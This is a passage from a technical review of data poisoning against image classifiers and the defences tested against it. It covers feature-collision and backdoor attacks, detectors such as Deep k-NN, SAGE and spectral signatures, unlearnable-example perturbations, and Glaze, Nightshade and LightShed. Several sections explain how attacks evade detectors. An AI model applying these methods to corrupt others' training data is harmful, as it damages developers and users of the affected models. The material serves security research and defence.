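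This check would detect both attacks on the 1,000-feature example. Altered and genuine samples of A differ by 3.16 on average in the direction the attacker moved the samples. The variance of the class in that direction is 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 3.16², or 2.6, compared with 1 in any other direction. The defender does not have to guess the direction, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing a different one.

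Detecting the attack this way takes a lot of data. With 1,000 samples in the class, chance alone would produce directions with a variance of about 4, so the attack's variance of 2.6 would hardly stand out. With 10,000 samples, chance would produce only about 1.7, and the attack would be conspicuous.

The defender also has to know what the variance should be. The example assumes it is 1 in every direction, and the theory needs a similar assumption about the genuine data. Photographs vary far more in some directions, such as overall brightness, than in others, so a direction with 2.6 times its normal variance would be hard to recognise without clean photographs for comparison.

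Finally, the check is much less sensitive to a small number of altered samples. If the attacker had altered only 1% of class A, the variance would have risen to 1.1, an increase too small to distinguish from chance even with 10,000 samples. Missing these changes would hardly matter for a nearest-centroid classifier, because so few small changes barely move the centroid. A neural network is more vulnerable, since altering a single training image can be enough to change its prediction on a chosen photograph.

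## Human inspection and tests on learned representations

Tests on raw pixels detect small changes so poorly that a defender may prefer to have people inspect the images. Zeng and colleagues measured how much this helps, using 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They applied a different attack to 10% of each set, recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies, and assigned three different annotators to each set. The annotators saw each picture with its label and decided whether it was clean and matched the label.

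| What the attacker changed | Tampered images the annotators missed | Tampered share of the images they passed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Label and features | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Features only | over 86% | at least 9.5% |
| Anything, if the annotators had guessed | about 90% | 10% |

The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the genuine images, and the last column assumes that this rate was the same for every kind of attack. In a set with feature-only changes, they would then have flagged about 82 of the 900 genuine images and at most 14 of the 100 altered ones. Flagging the same share of images at random would have caught nine or ten of the altered images.

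People are good at seeing whether a label fits a picture, but an altered sample passes that check because its label is correct. To catch it, they would have to notice a faint disturbance in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels without the original for comparison. All five feature-only attacks in the study were backdoors, and one had a budget of 16. The study included no targeted attacks, but those often use smaller budgets, so they would probably be no easier to see.

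Zeng and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 and note that larger pictures might give a different result. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test with both small and large pictures. Twenty people who had been told what backdoor triggers typically look like tried to pick the one altered image out of five. They did no better than chance at either size, but the test covered only one attack, which was designed to be invisible.

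### Reference sets that are not quite clean

Many defences rely on a small reference set that the defender believes is clean, as DUTI does with its trusted samples. Zeng and colleagues put a few tampered images into the reference sets of five such defences.

| Defence | What it is for | Tampered images in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the tampered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
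| Frequency detector | Finding tampered images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.1% found |
| MNTD | Recognising models with a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.628 |
| I-BAU | Removing a backdoor from a model | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% attack success |
| Neural Cleanse | Removing a backdoor from a model | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% attack success |
| MW-Net | Training despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

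(AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

Only I-BAU failed with less than 1% of images tampered with. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, and the other two results are for 3% and 20%. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless summarise the results as a sharp decline below 1%, and Han and colleagues repeat that summary for all five defences. The attacks also changed labels, so the experiment did not measure how much harm a few altered samples with true labels would do. Still, such samples could make up 9.5% of a set chosen by eye, far more than the proportions at which the first three defences failed.

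A program might select clean images better than a person, since it has to find only a small clean subset and can skip every doubtful image. Zeng and colleagues used each of five outlier tests to select the 100 least suspicious images from the attacked class.

| Basis of the outlier score | Feature collision | Narcissus backdoor | Flipped labels | BadNets backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% | 10% | 17% | 33% |
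| Pixel distance from the class centroid | 10% | 10% | 8% | 37% |
| Pixel distance from a class image reconstructed from the trained network | 27% | 100% | 7% | 38% |
| Main direction of variation in the learned representation | 13% | 6% | 17% | 24% |
| Loss early in training | 8% | 18% | 31% | 33% |
| Estimated influence of a sample on its own loss | 8% | 12% | 28% | 30% |

Each figure is the share of a selection that had been tampered with. Feature collision and Narcissus change only features, label flipping changes only labels, and BadNets stamps a small patch on an image and changes its label. No test was reliably better than choosing at random. In the worst result, the "clean" selection consisted entirely of altered images, probably because the image reconstructed from the network contained the backdoor's trigger.

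Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, searches for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. If tampering shifts the data, a model trained only on genuine samples should do badly on the tampered ones. Testing every split would take far too long, so a small second network gives each sample a weight based on its loss, and training adjusts this network to increase the model's loss on the other part. Meta-Sift does this five times, scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each image, and keeps the images with the highest average weights.

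The resulting sets of 1,000 images contained no tampered images in any of the main tests. On CIFAR-10, this was true when between 1% and 40% of the attacked class was altered, but not when half of it was. The method can also classify only about 5% of a dataset with confidence, so it can supply a reference set but cannot identify which of the other images are altered.

Meta-Sift's resistance to an attacker who knows about it is less certain than it looks. Zeng and colleagues disguised altered images with extra noise designed to give them high weights, and Meta-Sift still chose only clean images. But the noise also cut the success rate of the feature-only attack they tested from 100% to less than 10%. Noise that left the attack effective would be a harder test.

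### Why a normal-looking image can stand out

An altered image that people cannot distinguish from a genuine one, by eye or by pixel distance, may still stand out in a network's learned representations, because a tiny change in pixels can move an image's representation a long way. For example, a feature collision attack moves the representation of a dog picture close to that of a target fish picture, which leaves a sample labelled "dog" surrounded by samples labelled "fish". The attacker cannot easily avoid this, because the attack works by placing the picture near the target, whose neighbours are fish. Gradient matching leaves less of this kind of trace because it needs the altered images to push the model's parameters in a certain direction, wherever their representations lie.

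### Deep k-NN

Peri and colleagues turned this observation into a test called Deep k-NN, for "k nearest neighbours":

1. Compute the learned representation of every training sample with a trained network.
2. For each sample, find the k other samples whose representations are closest to it.
3. Find the most common label among those k neighbours.
4. If it differs from the sample's own label, discard the sample.
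5. Train the model on what is left.

If k is too small, altered samples can pass the test because they count as one another's neighbours. Suppose ten altered dogs lie close together among the fish. With k = 15, the neighbours of each might be the nine other altered dogs and six fish, so the most common label is "dog" and all ten pass. With k = 50, each has nine dogs and 41 fish as neighbours, so the test discards all ten. A k of more than twice the number of altered samples is therefore enough if the neighbourhood contains only these two classes. A defender does not know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of a class. If k is much larger, the neighbourhood of a genuine sample also includes many samples from other classes, and the test starts to discard good data.

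A similar problem can arise when the target belongs to a small class, which may have too few samples to outvote the altered ones. Copying the samples of small classes until all classes were the same size solved this in the reported tests.

In the main experiment, Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 feature-collision images and added each set to the clean CIFAR-10 data. These count as injected samples in this report, but that hardly affects Deep k-NN, which uses only a sample's position. Deep k-NN found 799 of the 800 and discarded 0.6% of the genuine images, and none of the attacks worked after this filtering. Centroid distance, also measured in the learned representation, found 395. A one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around each class and discards what falls outside it, found 168.

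Centroid distance did much better against the convex polytope attack. It found 509 of the 510 altered images, and Deep k-NN found all of them, but centroid distance discarded 9.1% of the genuine images while Deep k-NN discarded 4.3%. A crude test on the learned representation is therefore sometimes enough, without comparing labels. Comparing labels helps when altered samples are no further from their class centroid than many genuine ones.

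### A much lower detection rate in 2026

These results made Deep k-NN a standard point of comparison. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* still describes it as influential, with very high detection rates. But when Han and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 in October 2026, with 500 altered images at a time, it found 4% to 44% of them.

| Attack | Budget | Altered images found, of 500 | Genuine images discarded | Attack success before | Attack success after |
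|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 34 | 187 | 15% | 0% |
| Feature collision | 16 | 85 | 188 | 25% | 10% |
| Feature collision | 22 | 115 | 188 | 35% | 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | 8 | 65 | 187 | 100% | 20% |
| Bullseye polytope | 16 | 176 | 188 | 100% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 22 | 219 | 187 | 95% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 19 | 186 | 75% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 16 | 39 | 186 | 95% | 10% |
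| Gradient matching | 22 | 56 | 186 | 100% | 5% |

On the full dataset, both studies set k to 5,000, the size of a class, so the value of k does not explain the gap, but several other differences could.

Peri and colleagues counted only sets of images from successful attacks. A feature-collision attack usually fails because its images were not close enough to the target, and Deep k-NN would also miss such images. Han and colleagues averaged over all 20 trials of each attack, and at least 65% of their feature-collision attacks had failed even without a defence. This difference may explain much of the gap for feature collision, but not for bullseye polytope, which nearly always succeeded.

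The size of the changes also differed. Peri and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into every feature-collision image before adjusting it, and the attack only penalised large changes. Han and colleagues set a fixed budget for changes. In their results, Deep k-NN found about three times as many altered images at a budget of 22 as at 8 for all three attacks, so the size of the allowed change clearly affects how easily the test detects an altered image.

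The attacks have also changed. Bullseye polytope places the average of the altered images at the target, so no single image has to lie there, and gradient matching does not aim for the target's position. Peri and colleagues had warned that their test might be less effective when altered images do not cluster among images of another class.

The network that computes the representations may also matter. Peri and colleagues used one trained only on clean data. In the 2026 results, the number of genuine images discarded stays between 186 and 188 across all nine cases, which suggests that the same fixed network was used throughout and that mostly the same genuine images were discarded each time. If the attacker had prepared the altered images against a different network, their representations in this one could look ordinary.

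### Why a few discarded images may be enough

Attack success may have fallen so far, even though most of the altered images stayed in the dataset, because the images differ in how much they contribute. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) found that only some altered images are effective. As training proceeds, the gradients of these images move away from those of their own class and towards the target's. If Deep k-NN finds mainly these images, it can stop an attack while missing the rest. For bullseye polytope, discarding the images that moved furthest would also leave the average of the remaining ones further from the target.

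In the gradient-matching results, the undefended model was 94.9% accurate, but the model trained after Deep k-NN had discarded about 205 of 50,000 images was only 89.7% accurate. Removing 0.4% of the data should not lower accuracy by five percentage points. Accuracy was similarly low with every other defence in that comparison, between 87.9% and 91.2%, so the defended and undefended models were probably trained differently. That difference may also explain some of the drop in attack success from 75% to 10%. A control run that discarded 205 random images would have shown how much.

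The bullseye results are better evidence because Deep k-NN hardly changed the model's accuracy in those tests. But a failed attack does not prove that the dataset is clean. About 324 altered images remained after Deep k-NN had reduced bullseye polytope's success rate to zero at a budget of 16.

### Learning from two known cases

Han and colleagues proposed a different test, SAGE, for a defender who has already identified a few altered samples. By default it uses 22 verified images from the suspect dataset: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two altered ones. This is far too few to train a detector, so SAGE trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give similar representations to images of the same class. It then compares each remaining image i with each verified image j and calculates

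score(i) = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between the two representations, and gⱼ is 1 if the verified image is altered and 0 if it is clean. The number τ, which SAGE learns along with the network, determines how strongly the most similar images dominate. SAGE discards every image that scores 0.5 or more.

For example, suppose τ is 10 and an image has similarities of 0.9 and 0.85 to the two altered images, 0.7 to each of the two clean images of its class, and 0.2 to each of the other 18. Its score is 0.85, so SAGE discards it. An image with similarities of 0.7 to both altered images and 0.8 to both clean images of its class scores 0.26, so SAGE keeps it.

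On CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 altered images in all nine cases, and attack success fell to between 0% and 5%. It discarded 769 to 995 images in total, or 1.5–2.0% of the dataset, and 35–51% of those were unaltered. This is a good tradeoff for training a safe model, but it makes the discarded set an unreliable guide to which images an attacker altered.

The two known cases make the difference. Han and colleagues also used Meta-Sift as a filter by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, and found between 24 and 105 altered ones, where a random 1,000 would have included ten. (Meta-Sift's designers meant it to pick out the cleanest images, so the other end of its ranking is not a fair test of what it was built for.)

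SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it was tested with one attack and a budget of 8. It found 126 of 250 altered images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. With 20 trials, that is a drop from six successes to two, which could partly be chance. Han and colleagues infer that the attack needs most of its altered images to remain in the training set. They also warn that the CIFAR-100 network may be less useful for images unlike those it was trained on, such as medical scans.

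The verified clean images have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues drew them at random, SAGE needed about five verified altered images to find most of the others, and it discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. When the verified clean images were balanced across classes, it discarded about 200 in this test, somewhat fewer than in the main comparison.

Finding the first two altered images is the harder part. Altered images made up 1% of the dataset in these experiments, so even a perfect expert would have to examine about 200 random images to find two. Annotators like those in Zeng and colleagues' study would accept most altered images as genuine and wrongly flag many genuine ones, so both halves of the verified set would contain errors. SAGE assumes that the verified labels are right, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens if they are wrong. It therefore best suits a defender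 who has stronger evidence about a few files, such as hashes that no longer match and archived originals that show what changed.

Han and colleagues also discuss attackers who know about SAGE, but did not test any. Such an attacker could try to make altered images less similar to the verified altered ones, or more similar to the clean ones. Both would be difficult without SAGE's network and without knowing which images the defender had verified. An attacker with neither could still make the altered images as different from one another as possible, so that knowing two of them would help little in identifying the other 498. This would probably weaken each image's effect on the model, but nobody has measured by how much.

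### EPIC's cost in genuine data

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* proposes EPIC, a defence that needs no verified images. It relies on the finding that the gradients of effective altered images soon differ from one another and from those of other images in their class. During training, EPIC groups samples by their gradients and drops those left isolated. Dropping the samples with the highest loss or lowest confidence removed more genuine data than EPIC did and still missed effective altered images.

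In Han and colleagues' benchmark, EPIC reduced attack success about as much as Deep k-NN did but discarded far more images. When only the final layer was trained, EPIC discarded about 9,200 of 50,000 images, including 374 to 481 of the 500 altered ones. A random choice of that size would have included about 92. When the network was trained from scratch against gradient matching, EPIC discarded 19,400 to 20,200 images, around 40% of the dataset, but fewer than 60 of the altered ones. A random 40% would have included about 200.

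In the second case, EPIC kept altered images more often than genuine ones, but attack success still fell to 5–10%. EPIC may have removed just the few altered images the attack depended on, as its designers intended, but the unexplained loss of accuracy in the gradient-matching comparison makes it hard to be sure. On Tiny ImageNet, EPIC discarded 40% of the data, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.7%, and the attack succeeded as often as before. A list of the images EPIC dropped would be of little use as evidence of tampering.

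### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Backdoors leave a different trace, because all the altered samples contain the same or a similar trigger. As the model learns to use it, their representations shift in a common direction, which *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes as a dominant outlier direction within the class. Spectral signatures look for this direction. For each class, the test subtracts the average representation, finds the direction v in which the rest varies most, and gives sample i the outlier score

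s(i) = ((f(xᵢ) − μ) · v)²

where μ is the average. This is the variance check from robust statistics again, applied inside a network. Activation clustering reduces the same representations to about ten numbers per sample, splits each class into two clusters, and treats the smaller one as suspect.

Both work best when altered samples are a clear minority. If the two groups are a distance D apart along v and altered samples make up a share q of the class, the altered samples lie (1 − q)D from the class average along v, and the genuine samples lie qD from it. When q is 9%, the altered samples score about 100 times as high as the genuine ones. When q is 33%, they score four times as high, and when q is 50%, the two groups score the same.

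Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, found this pattern on CIFAR-10. The attacker stamped a patch on images from other classes and relabelled them as the target class, so this was not a clean-label attack. When 1%, 5% and 10% of the dataset was tampered with, the tampered images made up about 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class. The AUC of spectral signatures was 0.93, 0.81 and 0.55 at these rates, and the last is close to guessing. Activation clustering found 96% of the tampered images at the 5% rate but none at 10%, where neither cluster was small enough to count as suspicious. At 10%, the backdoor worked on 97% of test images.

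Results on clean-label backdoors also depend on the attack. Han and colleagues tested four such attacks on CIFAR-10, each altering 10% of one class. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by estimating the average and the normal variation in a way that tampered samples distort less.

| Attack success rate | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
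| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Narcissus adds one optimised pattern to every altered image. Both older tests stopped most of the attack, though accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. In the "Wicked" attacks, the attacker uses simpler triggers but carefully chooses which images of the class to alter. Activation clustering had almost no effect on these attacks, and they still worked on 27–46% of images even after SAGE was applied.

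*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar split for event cameras, which record changes in brightness as a stream of timed events. The attack changes when events occur but not how many occur at each pixel. Against its most effective version, activation clustering found none of the altered samples in any of six combinations of dataset and network. Spectral signatures found every altered sample in two of the six, while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine ones, but were unreliable in the other four. Counting the events in each time step and comparing the counts with those of clean recordings found every altered sample in all six. Both representation tests first averaged each recording over time, which removed most of the evidence.

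### Can a planted pattern be told from a natural one?

Every test so far works on some attacks and fails on others. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this is unavoidable. They use "feature" to mean any recognisable property of an image, such as the presence of a hat. We call this a "pattern" here, because "feature" can also mean a single input value.

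Khaddaj and colleagues start with patterns that nobody planted. In ImageNet, tennis balls appear mostly in pictures labelled "tennis ball", so adding a small one to another picture can change a model's answer. Deer antlers have the same effect in CIFAR-10. An attacker could use either as a trigger without changing the training data. The researchers then planted a pattern of the same kind by pasting hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet. The labels were still correct and the pictures were fairly plausible, but the trained model leaned towards "cat" whenever someone added a hat to another image.

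Two datasets could be identical, file for file, even though an attacker pasted the hats into one and the photographers of the other happened to like cats in hats. A test that uses only the dataset must return the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. To do better, it needs an assumption about what untampered data look like or about what attackers do.

Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind existing defences. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that altered and clean samples separate in the learned representation. Other methods assume that a trigger is small, or that altered samples do not help a model classify clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption behind a defence can try to violate it.

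The argument is hard to fault, but it applies most directly to changes that could have happened naturally. A change of 8 steps per pixel is far smaller than a pasted hat, but it may leave a texture that no camera produces, and a test could look for that texture. The test would still depend on an assumption, as the argument requires, but an assumption about cameras is much safer than one about how often cats wear hats.

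In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) altered numerical records of harmless programs so that a malware detector would learn to trust a trigger made of particular feature values. The versions of the attack differed only in these values. They then applied Isolation Forest, an outlier test that scores a sample by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest.

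When the trigger consisted of rare values, the test removed every altered record. When it consisted of values that already occurred together in harmless programs, the test removed almost none. On one dataset, with the altered records chosen for their similarity to malware, the first version succeeded 98% of the time and the second 87%. With records chosen at random, the success rates were 78% and 47%. Natural-looking triggers thus escaped detection, as Khaddaj and colleagues would expect, but they were also less effective. The most typical patterns of all, copied from representative harmless programs, succeeded only 6% of the time with random records. (Utomo and colleagues changed only the recorded values and did not build working programs with them.)

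Deep k-NN's results also support the argument. In each of Han and colleagues' nine cases, Deep k-NN rejected about 187 genuine photographs that lay among another class, as an altered sample would.

Since some assumption is necessary, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that an attacker cannot violate without weakening the attack, namely that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the dataset. They define the strength of a pattern as

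s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on samples with the pattern when exactly k training samples contain it. A strong pattern is one for which a single extra example makes a large difference. To estimate this, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each of eight backdoor attacks, four of them clean-label.

Measuring the strength of the known trigger separated backdoored images from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97 in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, there were so many backdoored images that one more made no difference, and training on smaller parts of the data solved this. A real defender does not know the trigger, though, and when the algorithm had to search for the strongest pattern itself, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.96.

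Discarding the 10% of images with the highest scores still stopped all four clean-label backdoors. The models were then roughly 84% accurate on images both with and without the trigger, though their accuracy on ordinary images fell by two or three percentage points. Spectral signatures did as well on two of the four and only partly worked on the others. Activation clustering helped little. All eight attacks used standard artificial triggers, however, so the experiment does not show whether the assumption would hold for something like the hats, where a natural pattern might be stronger.

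A high score cannot establish that someone altered a dataset. Even an untouched dataset has a strongest pattern, and the method would discard 10% of that dataset too. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, since a natural pattern that works better than the planted one is just as dangerous to the model. To establish tampering, the defender needs information from outside the dataset, such as an original file, a hash or a record of who changed what.

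## When every sample has been altered

Outlier tests, Deep k-NN and spectral signatures all look for a minority of samples that differ from the rest. If someone has altered every sample, or every sample of one class, there is no unaltered majority to compare them with. Whoever publishes the data can easily do this, though an outsider rarely can. Artists can alter all their pictures before posting them, and a social-media company can alter every photograph it displays. Most research on such changes therefore presents them as protection against unwanted training. A dishonest data vendor could also make these changes and sell a dataset that trains useless models.

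### Why removing samples doesn't help

Suppose the attacker in the 1,000-feature example lowers every feature by 0.05 in all of class A's samples, instead of by 0.1 in a fifth of them. A's centroid moves from 0.05 to 0 in every feature, and the boundary on the total moves from 0 to −25. On new, unaltered samples, the error rate on B rises from 5.7% to 21%, while the error rate on A falls to 0.9%.

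All of A's samples moved to the wrong place together with their centroid, so they still form a single group, and their distances from the centroid and from one another are unchanged. The variance is still 1 in every direction, so the variance check finds nothing either.

Suppose the defender keeps only a set S of A's samples. If δ is the shift, then

average of (xᵢ + δ) over S = (average of xᵢ over S) + δ

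The shift remains no matter which samples the defender keeps. More data from the same source would not help either, because those samples would carry the same shift.

Statisticians call this local contamination. Every sample may be shifted, but only slightly, whereas strong contamination is limited to a share of the data. The error can be as large as the shift, because the shifted data can't be distinguished from unaltered data drawn from a slightly different population. The perturbation budget limits the damage, but only loosely when there are many features. Lowering each of the 1,000 features by 0.1 moves a sample by 3.16, the entire distance between the two classes.

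*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) describes how Tao and colleagues formalised the problem for neural networks. In their formulation, the attacker chooses the most harmful dataset within an "∞-Wasserstein ball", the set of all datasets that can be made by moving each sample no further than a fixed distance.

### Error-minimising changes

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known method in *Unlearnable Examples*. They look for changes δᵢ to the training images that solve

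min over θ, min over δ: average of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is a network with parameters θ, yᵢ is the true label of image xᵢ, L is the loss, and no feature changes by more than the budget. This is an odd objective for an attack, since both minimisations help the network fit its training data. But a sample with almost no loss also has almost no gradient, so it barely changes the parameters during training. Huang and colleagues alternate between training a network for a few steps and adjusting the images to lower its loss further. They stop when the network makes hardly any errors on the altered images. A developer's network can then fit the data by responding to the added patterns, without learning much about birds or lorries.

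ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images fell from 94.8% to 19.9% when each training image had its own pattern, with a budget of 8. Guessing would give 10%. When all the images in a class shared one pattern, accuracy fell to 16.4%. The patterns also worked on types of network that Huang and colleagues had not used to make them. For example, separate patterns reduced VGG-11's accuracy from 91.3% to 29.0%.

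### Error-maximising changes

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) did the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They started with a network that they had already trained on clean data, kept its parameters θ* fixed, and looked for the changes that solve

max over δ: sum of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ)

Here F(x; θ*) is the trained network's output for image x. The altered images are ordinary adversarial examples, like those Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool trained models, but here they serve as training data with their true labels. In a second version, the attacker chooses a wrong class g(yᵢ) for each true class yᵢ and minimises the loss for that wrong class. For example, the trained network's output for every dog image moves towards "cat".

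With a budget of 8, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.6% to 6.3%, which is worse than guessing. On ImageNet, the first version reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, and the version with chosen wrong classes reduced it to 1.5%.

Accuracy can fall below chance because the network learns to associate patterns with the wrong classes. An altered image of a dog contains faint patterns that networks associate with cats, but it is still labeled "dog", so the new network learns that these patterns mean "dog" and classifies real cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found that the new networks confused the same classes that the attack had paired. When they replaced the true labels with the classes that the original network assigned to the altered images, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%.

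Huang and colleagues had reported that error-maximising changes to individual images do not stop a network from learning. Later evidence favours Fowl and colleagues. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the dataset Fowl's team had released, the network reached only 8.0% accuracy. Huang and colleagues put less effort into optimising their changes, which may explain part of the difference.

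### A few unaltered samples change the result

Both methods lose most of their effect on overall accuracy if some of the training data are unaltered. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared networks trained on only the unaltered part of CIFAR-10 with networks trained on the whole dataset.

| Share of images altered | Accuracy with the unaltered part only | With error-minimising images as well | With error-maximising images as well |
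|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| 100% | – | 19.9% | 6.3% |

Altering 90% of the data achieves little as an indiscriminate attack but still works fairly well as protection. Adding 45,000 altered images to 5,000 unaltered ones raised accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, while adding 45,000 unaltered images would have raised it by about 12.

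Leaving even 5% of the data unaltered makes a large difference. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 95% of the images altered reached 76% to 84% accuracy. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) presents an attack designed for partly altered data, but it needed a budget of 25 and had to alter at least 40% of the images.

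Altering every sample in one class is more practical than altering the whole training set. When Yu and colleagues applied error-minimising changes to one CIFAR-10 class, the trained network's accuracy was 2.4% on that class and 94.6% on the other nine. In face recognition, each person is a class, so people who alter all their own photographs can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues altered the training photographs of 50 people out of 10,575. The trained network recognised those 50 people in 16% of their unaltered photographs and everyone else in 86%.

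However, many face-recognition systems compare the learned representations of two photographs instead of choosing from a fixed list of people. The same network still did this well for the 50 people, because it had learned from the other 10,525 how to represent faces in general. Such comparisons became nearly useless only when Huang and colleagues altered everyone's photographs, which lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.53. A few people who alter their own photographs would therefore get little protection from this kind of system.

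### Networks learn the pattern instead of the object

Yu and colleagues wanted to know why opposite objectives have such similar effects. They subtracted each original image from its altered version, gave the remaining pattern the image's label, and trained a linear model on the patterns alone. It classified between 91.5% and 100% of them correctly, depending on the attack, while a linear model trained on the original images reached only 49.9%. They concluded that the patterns act as shortcuts. A network may learn an added pattern instead of the object, just as a network trained on images of cows mostly on grass may learn to recognise grass instead of cows.

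To test this, they made simple patterns that a linear model could separate, using random blocks and no information about the images or any network. Training on images with these patterns reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 13.5%. Generating patterns for the whole dataset took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for either of the optimised methods. The blocks were necessary because random cropping and flipping during training defeated the attack when neighbouring pixels had unrelated values.

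A linear model can easily detect a pattern too faint for people to see. Suppose each CIFAR-10 class has its own random pattern, which raises or lowers each of an image's 3,072 values by 8 of 255 steps, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. To look for a pattern, a linear model can subtract the average image, multiply each remaining value by the pattern's value at that point, and add up the products. The pattern adds 3,072 × 0.031², or about 3, to the sum. A typical image is 13.9 from the average, so its content contributes only about 0.031 × 13.9, or 0.4, because the random signs mostly cancel.

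Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) tried such patterns in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. A linear model that used the ten patterns as its weights classified 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images correctly. They also proved that a linear model can separate the altered classes given enough features, but their formula guarantees nothing at CIFAR-10's size.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found an exception to the linear explanation. Autoregressive patterns, in which each pixel's value depends on its neighbours, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.8%. But a linear model correctly classified only 39.6% of these patterns, compared with 53.9% of clean images. A small convolutional network can separate them, so a pattern may work because it is simple to learn, whether or not a linear model can learn it.

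They also tested whether networks really ignore the objects. They took networks trained on altered images, kept the early layers fixed, and retrained the final layer on 5,000 clean images. With random, untrained early layers, this gave an accuracy of 36%. With early layers trained on error-maximising images, it gave 70%, so those networks had learned a good deal about the objects. The result for error-minimising images was only 40% with separate patterns and 34% with shared ones, which fits the shortcut account much better. (Each figure is the best from any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic.)

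These results weaken the claim that altered images contain nothing useful, but they do not give a practical way to recover from the attack. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, a network trained on 5,000 clean images alone reached 82% accuracy.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists use similar changes against image generators, which learn from pictures with captions. Someone can imitate an artist by training a generator further on a few of that artist's pictures. Glaze is a free program that slightly changes a picture so that a generator's learned representation no longer captures its style. Nightshade, from the same team, changes a picture so that its representation matches a different subject from the one in the caption, much as a feature collision does. The University of Cambridge reports that people have downloaded the two programs almost nine million times.

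*Glaze* (2023) reports that its protection survives smoothing of the pixels, but acknowledges that it may not withstand future methods and that imitators can still use older, unprotected works. *Nightshade* (2023) presents its tool as a deterrent to companies that ignore requests not to use pictures for training. The tool can work with a small number of samples, so artists do not have to alter every picture of a subject. Model developers who want to filter out the altered pictures may have to check billions of images. Even successful filtering would serve the artists' purpose, according to the paper, because it would keep their pictures out of the training set.

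That argument assumes that a developer who detects an altered picture will discard it. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues showed that a developer could instead remove the changes and keep the picture. Because the protection tools are public, anyone can run them on ordinary pictures and obtain as many examples of their patterns as needed. LightShed learns from these examples to estimate the added pattern in a new picture. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes, it then subtracts the estimate:

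cleaned image = altered image − estimated pattern

LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade and wrongly flagged none of the unaltered ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that it works against Glaze, and that a single model can recognise the patterns of several tools. LightShed is therefore a very good way to check a dataset for changes made by known tools, but it may miss changes made by a private method if there are no examples to train on.

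*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) had already tested Glaze and two similar tools and found their protection unreliable. The Glaze team declined to provide code with an adjustable budget, so the researchers used the public program at its highest setting. This makes the comparison between tools less exact, but it tests the strongest protection an artist could choose. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team responded to some removal methods with version 2.1, which they said was more resistant.

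An update cannot protect copies that someone has already downloaded. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues stress that a published image has to withstand every later removal method, while a developer who wants to use it can wait for one that works. Glaze and Nightshade may still deter developers who do not want the expense of cleaning pictures, and they make an artist's objection harder to overlook. The evidence that they do not provide lasting protection is much stronger. Foerster says the aim of the work is to show that artists need more resilient tools.

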